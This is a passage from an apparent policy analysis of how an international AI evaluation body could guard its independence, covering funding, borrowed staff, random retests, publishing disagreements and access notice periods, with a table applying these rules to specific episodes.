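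It is hard to decide what counts as support. UK AISI tells developers about weaknesses so that they can fix them, and a very broad definition of support would bar it from ever judging a model it had helped make safer. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more practical rule. The evaluator describes the fault and the evidence that would show it had been fixed, but never designs the repair. The developer makes the repair, and the evaluator tests again.

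A body that followed this rule would lose some income and know less about how developers build safeguards. Even if everyone obeyed it, the rule might not keep the body's judgement independent, because evaluators and company staff often share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter.

Kalkar and colleagues would also keep the organisation that licenses evaluators from doing evaluations itself. This avoids a conflict of interest, but a body that never runs tests may lose the ability to recognise a bad test. Their plan partly addresses this problem by sending disputed findings to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. Someone at the licensing body would still need enough expertise to understand why the two groups disagreed.

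### Money and staff

A body's funders can influence it without mentioning a result. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI evaluations with credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. They propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund in advance, with a separate administrator choosing and paying the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or inadequate qualifications, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from such a fund, though the argument about incentives doesn't depend on their motives.

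Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary fund, with the Frontier Model Forum raising the first money. The fund could start without a law, but companies could stop paying. A trust only partly solves this. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

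Governments would probably fund an international body. Euratom's trouble with monthly spending approvals suggests that they should give the body a budget for several years. The body should also have some money that members can't redirect to their own requests. The drawback is that members couldn't quickly cut the budget if the body were wasting it. They could also still punish the body when its budget was up for renewal.

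None of these proposals limits secondments, in which a member lends staff to the shared body. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for evaluators who work inside a developer, but mainly to protect the developer's secrets. They also worry that evaluators who stay long may become less independent, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review their findings.

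Nuclear inspection and bank supervision suggest firmer limits on borrowed staff. The IAEA uses only full-time employees as inspectors, while national authorities appraise the supervisors they send to the ECB's teams. A shared AI body could borrow testers but appraise their work itself and keep them away from their own country's models. These rules would guard against borrowed staff protecting their employers. They would be hardest to apply to British and American staff, whose expertise is the most useful, and staff hoping for a promotion when they return home might still be cautious.

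### Retesting and publishing disagreements

Kalkar and colleagues come close to proposing random retesting. The licensing body would review a random selection of completed evaluations, plus any that were especially important or drew credible complaints. They borrow this approach from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors. Separately, their fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

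But in their plan, reviews are chosen at random, while money for a retest requires a documented reason. A reviewer could miss a serious mistake in a file that looks in order. A shared body could spend part of a veto-free reserve on randomly chosen retests. As the earlier calculation showed, even a few can have a good chance of exposing a faulty report. These retests would usually confirm what the body already believed, so their budget would be tempting to cut. The body would also need access to the models.

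Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced visits to developers, a method nuclear and food inspectors already use. A surprise visit can show how a company normally works, but the company may need time to vet the visitors and might have to pause a large training run. A shared body could get much of the same benefit with less disruption by not revealing which reports it will retest until members have submitted all their reports.

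The body must also be able to publish its findings. Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, evaluators keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer may remove narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator then tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes visible in the record and make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

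These rules make it harder for a body to soften findings to please an important member, but that member may then leave or share less. The rules could also fail if members define "sensitive" for themselves, as the Network's members now decide what is "appropriate" to share.

### Ending access and taking work back

The same proposals don't require notice before a government or company withdraws access. A notice period would fit into the written terms that Adan and colleagues recommend. For example, a developer might have to give 90 days' notice and its reasons. The agreement would need to cover future models as well as current ones, because the access UK AISI lost in September was to a new model. Developers would want an exception for emergencies, since a notice period would limit their freedom to respond to a security problem. A government could use that exception as a loophole.

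A body also needs to be able to take back work it has delegated. Kalkar and colleagues propose making evaluators' licences revocable and pausing new assignments after serious or repeated failures. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

Revoking a licence doesn't get the work done, however, as the FAA's dependence on Boeing's staff shows. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating work among qualified evaluators, which would keep more than one of them practised. A shared body could go further and require two institutes to be able to run each important test, at least one outside the country that built the model. This would be expensive, and at first Britain and Singapore might be the only realistic choices for many tests.

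### Would the rules have helped?

The table applies the rules to the agentic exercise, UK AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1, and the companies' planned standards body, SAFA. The entries are judgements about what would probably happen. "AI proposal" means someone has proposed the rule for AI evaluation, even if they borrowed it from another field.

| Rule | Basis | Agentic joint test | US–UK access episode | SAFA |
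| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each participant leads a strand | AI proposal | Kenya could have set the scoring for its tasks | No effect | Would help only if SAFA had members besides its founders |
| Direct access on written, multi-year terms | AI proposal | Kenya could have run and repeated the tests | Might have helped against a request, but not an order | Essential if SAFA tests models |
| Checked scorers and reusable tools | AI proposal | Would have made scores in Kiswahili more reliable | No effect | Would let outsiders repeat its tests |
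| AEF-1 | AI proposal | Would have exposed the limits on Kenya's role | Britain had no model to evaluate | Would give auditors more time and freedom |
| No support for models the body audits | AI proposal, with a parallel in accounting | Little effect, since the Network audited nobody | Little effect | SAFA couldn't help with tests and then judge them |
| Protected, multi-year budget | AI proposal based on auditing, plus Euratom's experience | Could have paid for members' computing | No effect | Founders couldn't cut funding after a bad result |
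| Limits on borrowed staff | Inferred from nuclear inspection and banking | Little effect, since the Network has no known staff of its own | No effect | Founders' employees couldn't judge their own models |
| Random retests without a veto | Combines two parts of an AI proposal | Could have checked the leaders' results | Impossible without the model | Would check the auditors it accredits |
| Right to publish disagreements and missing access | AI proposal | Members could have published separately | Britain's loss of access could have been public from the first day | A founder couldn't hide a refusal |
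| Notice before access ends | Inferred from the access episode | Little effect | Might have bought time if the agreement covered new models | A founder couldn't withdraw overnight |
| Power to take work back | AI proposal, plus aircraft certification | Little effect, since no central body had delegated the work | No effect | SAFA could drop a poor auditor |

The rules would have helped Britain least, because most of them govern relations between an evaluator and a developer, and neither could have overruled the White House. UK AISI could still have followed the rule about publishing gaps by announcing that it didn't have Anthropic's model. This wouldn't have restored access, but other members would have known immediately that nobody outside the US was testing Mythos 5.1.

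SAFA could benefit most from these rules, since its founders apparently haven't settled its charter. They could include a budget for retests that nobody can veto before anyone knows whose model will do badly. Agreement will be much harder once a founder gets an embarrassing result. The founders could also later vote to remove any rules they adopt, so changes should require the consent of people the companies don't employ.

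No rule in the table stops a strong member from leaving, and several give it more reason to. A government that already has excellent testers may not want to share control of the scoring, pay for retests of its own work and have its mistakes published. Reusable tools and a second qualified tester would limit the damage if it left.

### Secrecy, small members and scarce experts

The right to publish needs limits, because some test results are dangerous to share. The Network hasn't settled what evaluators should share, though the AI Security Institute notes that openness is less of a problem for harmless capabilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure.

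Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and the licensing body, and would tell the public what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. The workshop participants also favoured several levels of disclosure, according to Jackson and colleagues, with detailed scenarios going only to trusted technical bodies. A shared body could therefore announce that it had failed to reproduce a member's conclusion about biological risk without publishing the test. When even this would tell attackers which model to try, the body could delay the announcement while the developer fixed the problem, as long as the delay had an end date that the member couldn't extend alone.

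Small members can't run every test, and forcing them to try would waste money. An institute with about two dozen staff might reasonably prefer to write tasks and let Singapore run them. Broad participation can also make a body slower and easier to pressure. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants saw this in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, where the need for consensus allowed governments with an interest in cautious estimates to press for them.

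It would be better to give every member the right, but not the duty, to lead a strand and rerun a test. Each report could then record, in a sentence or two per member, whether that member had declined the offer or lacked the means to accept it. Adan and colleagues couldn't settle that question for Kenya and Canada.

Strict separation from developers could leave a shared body with nobody who understands the models. Kalkar and colleagues write that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them work for developers. The EU's fairly lenient conflict-of-interest rules for outside experts are one response to this shortage. A shared body could hire former company employees but keep them away from models they helped build. These employees might also judge a former employer's rivals too harshly, so someone with a different background should check their conclusions.
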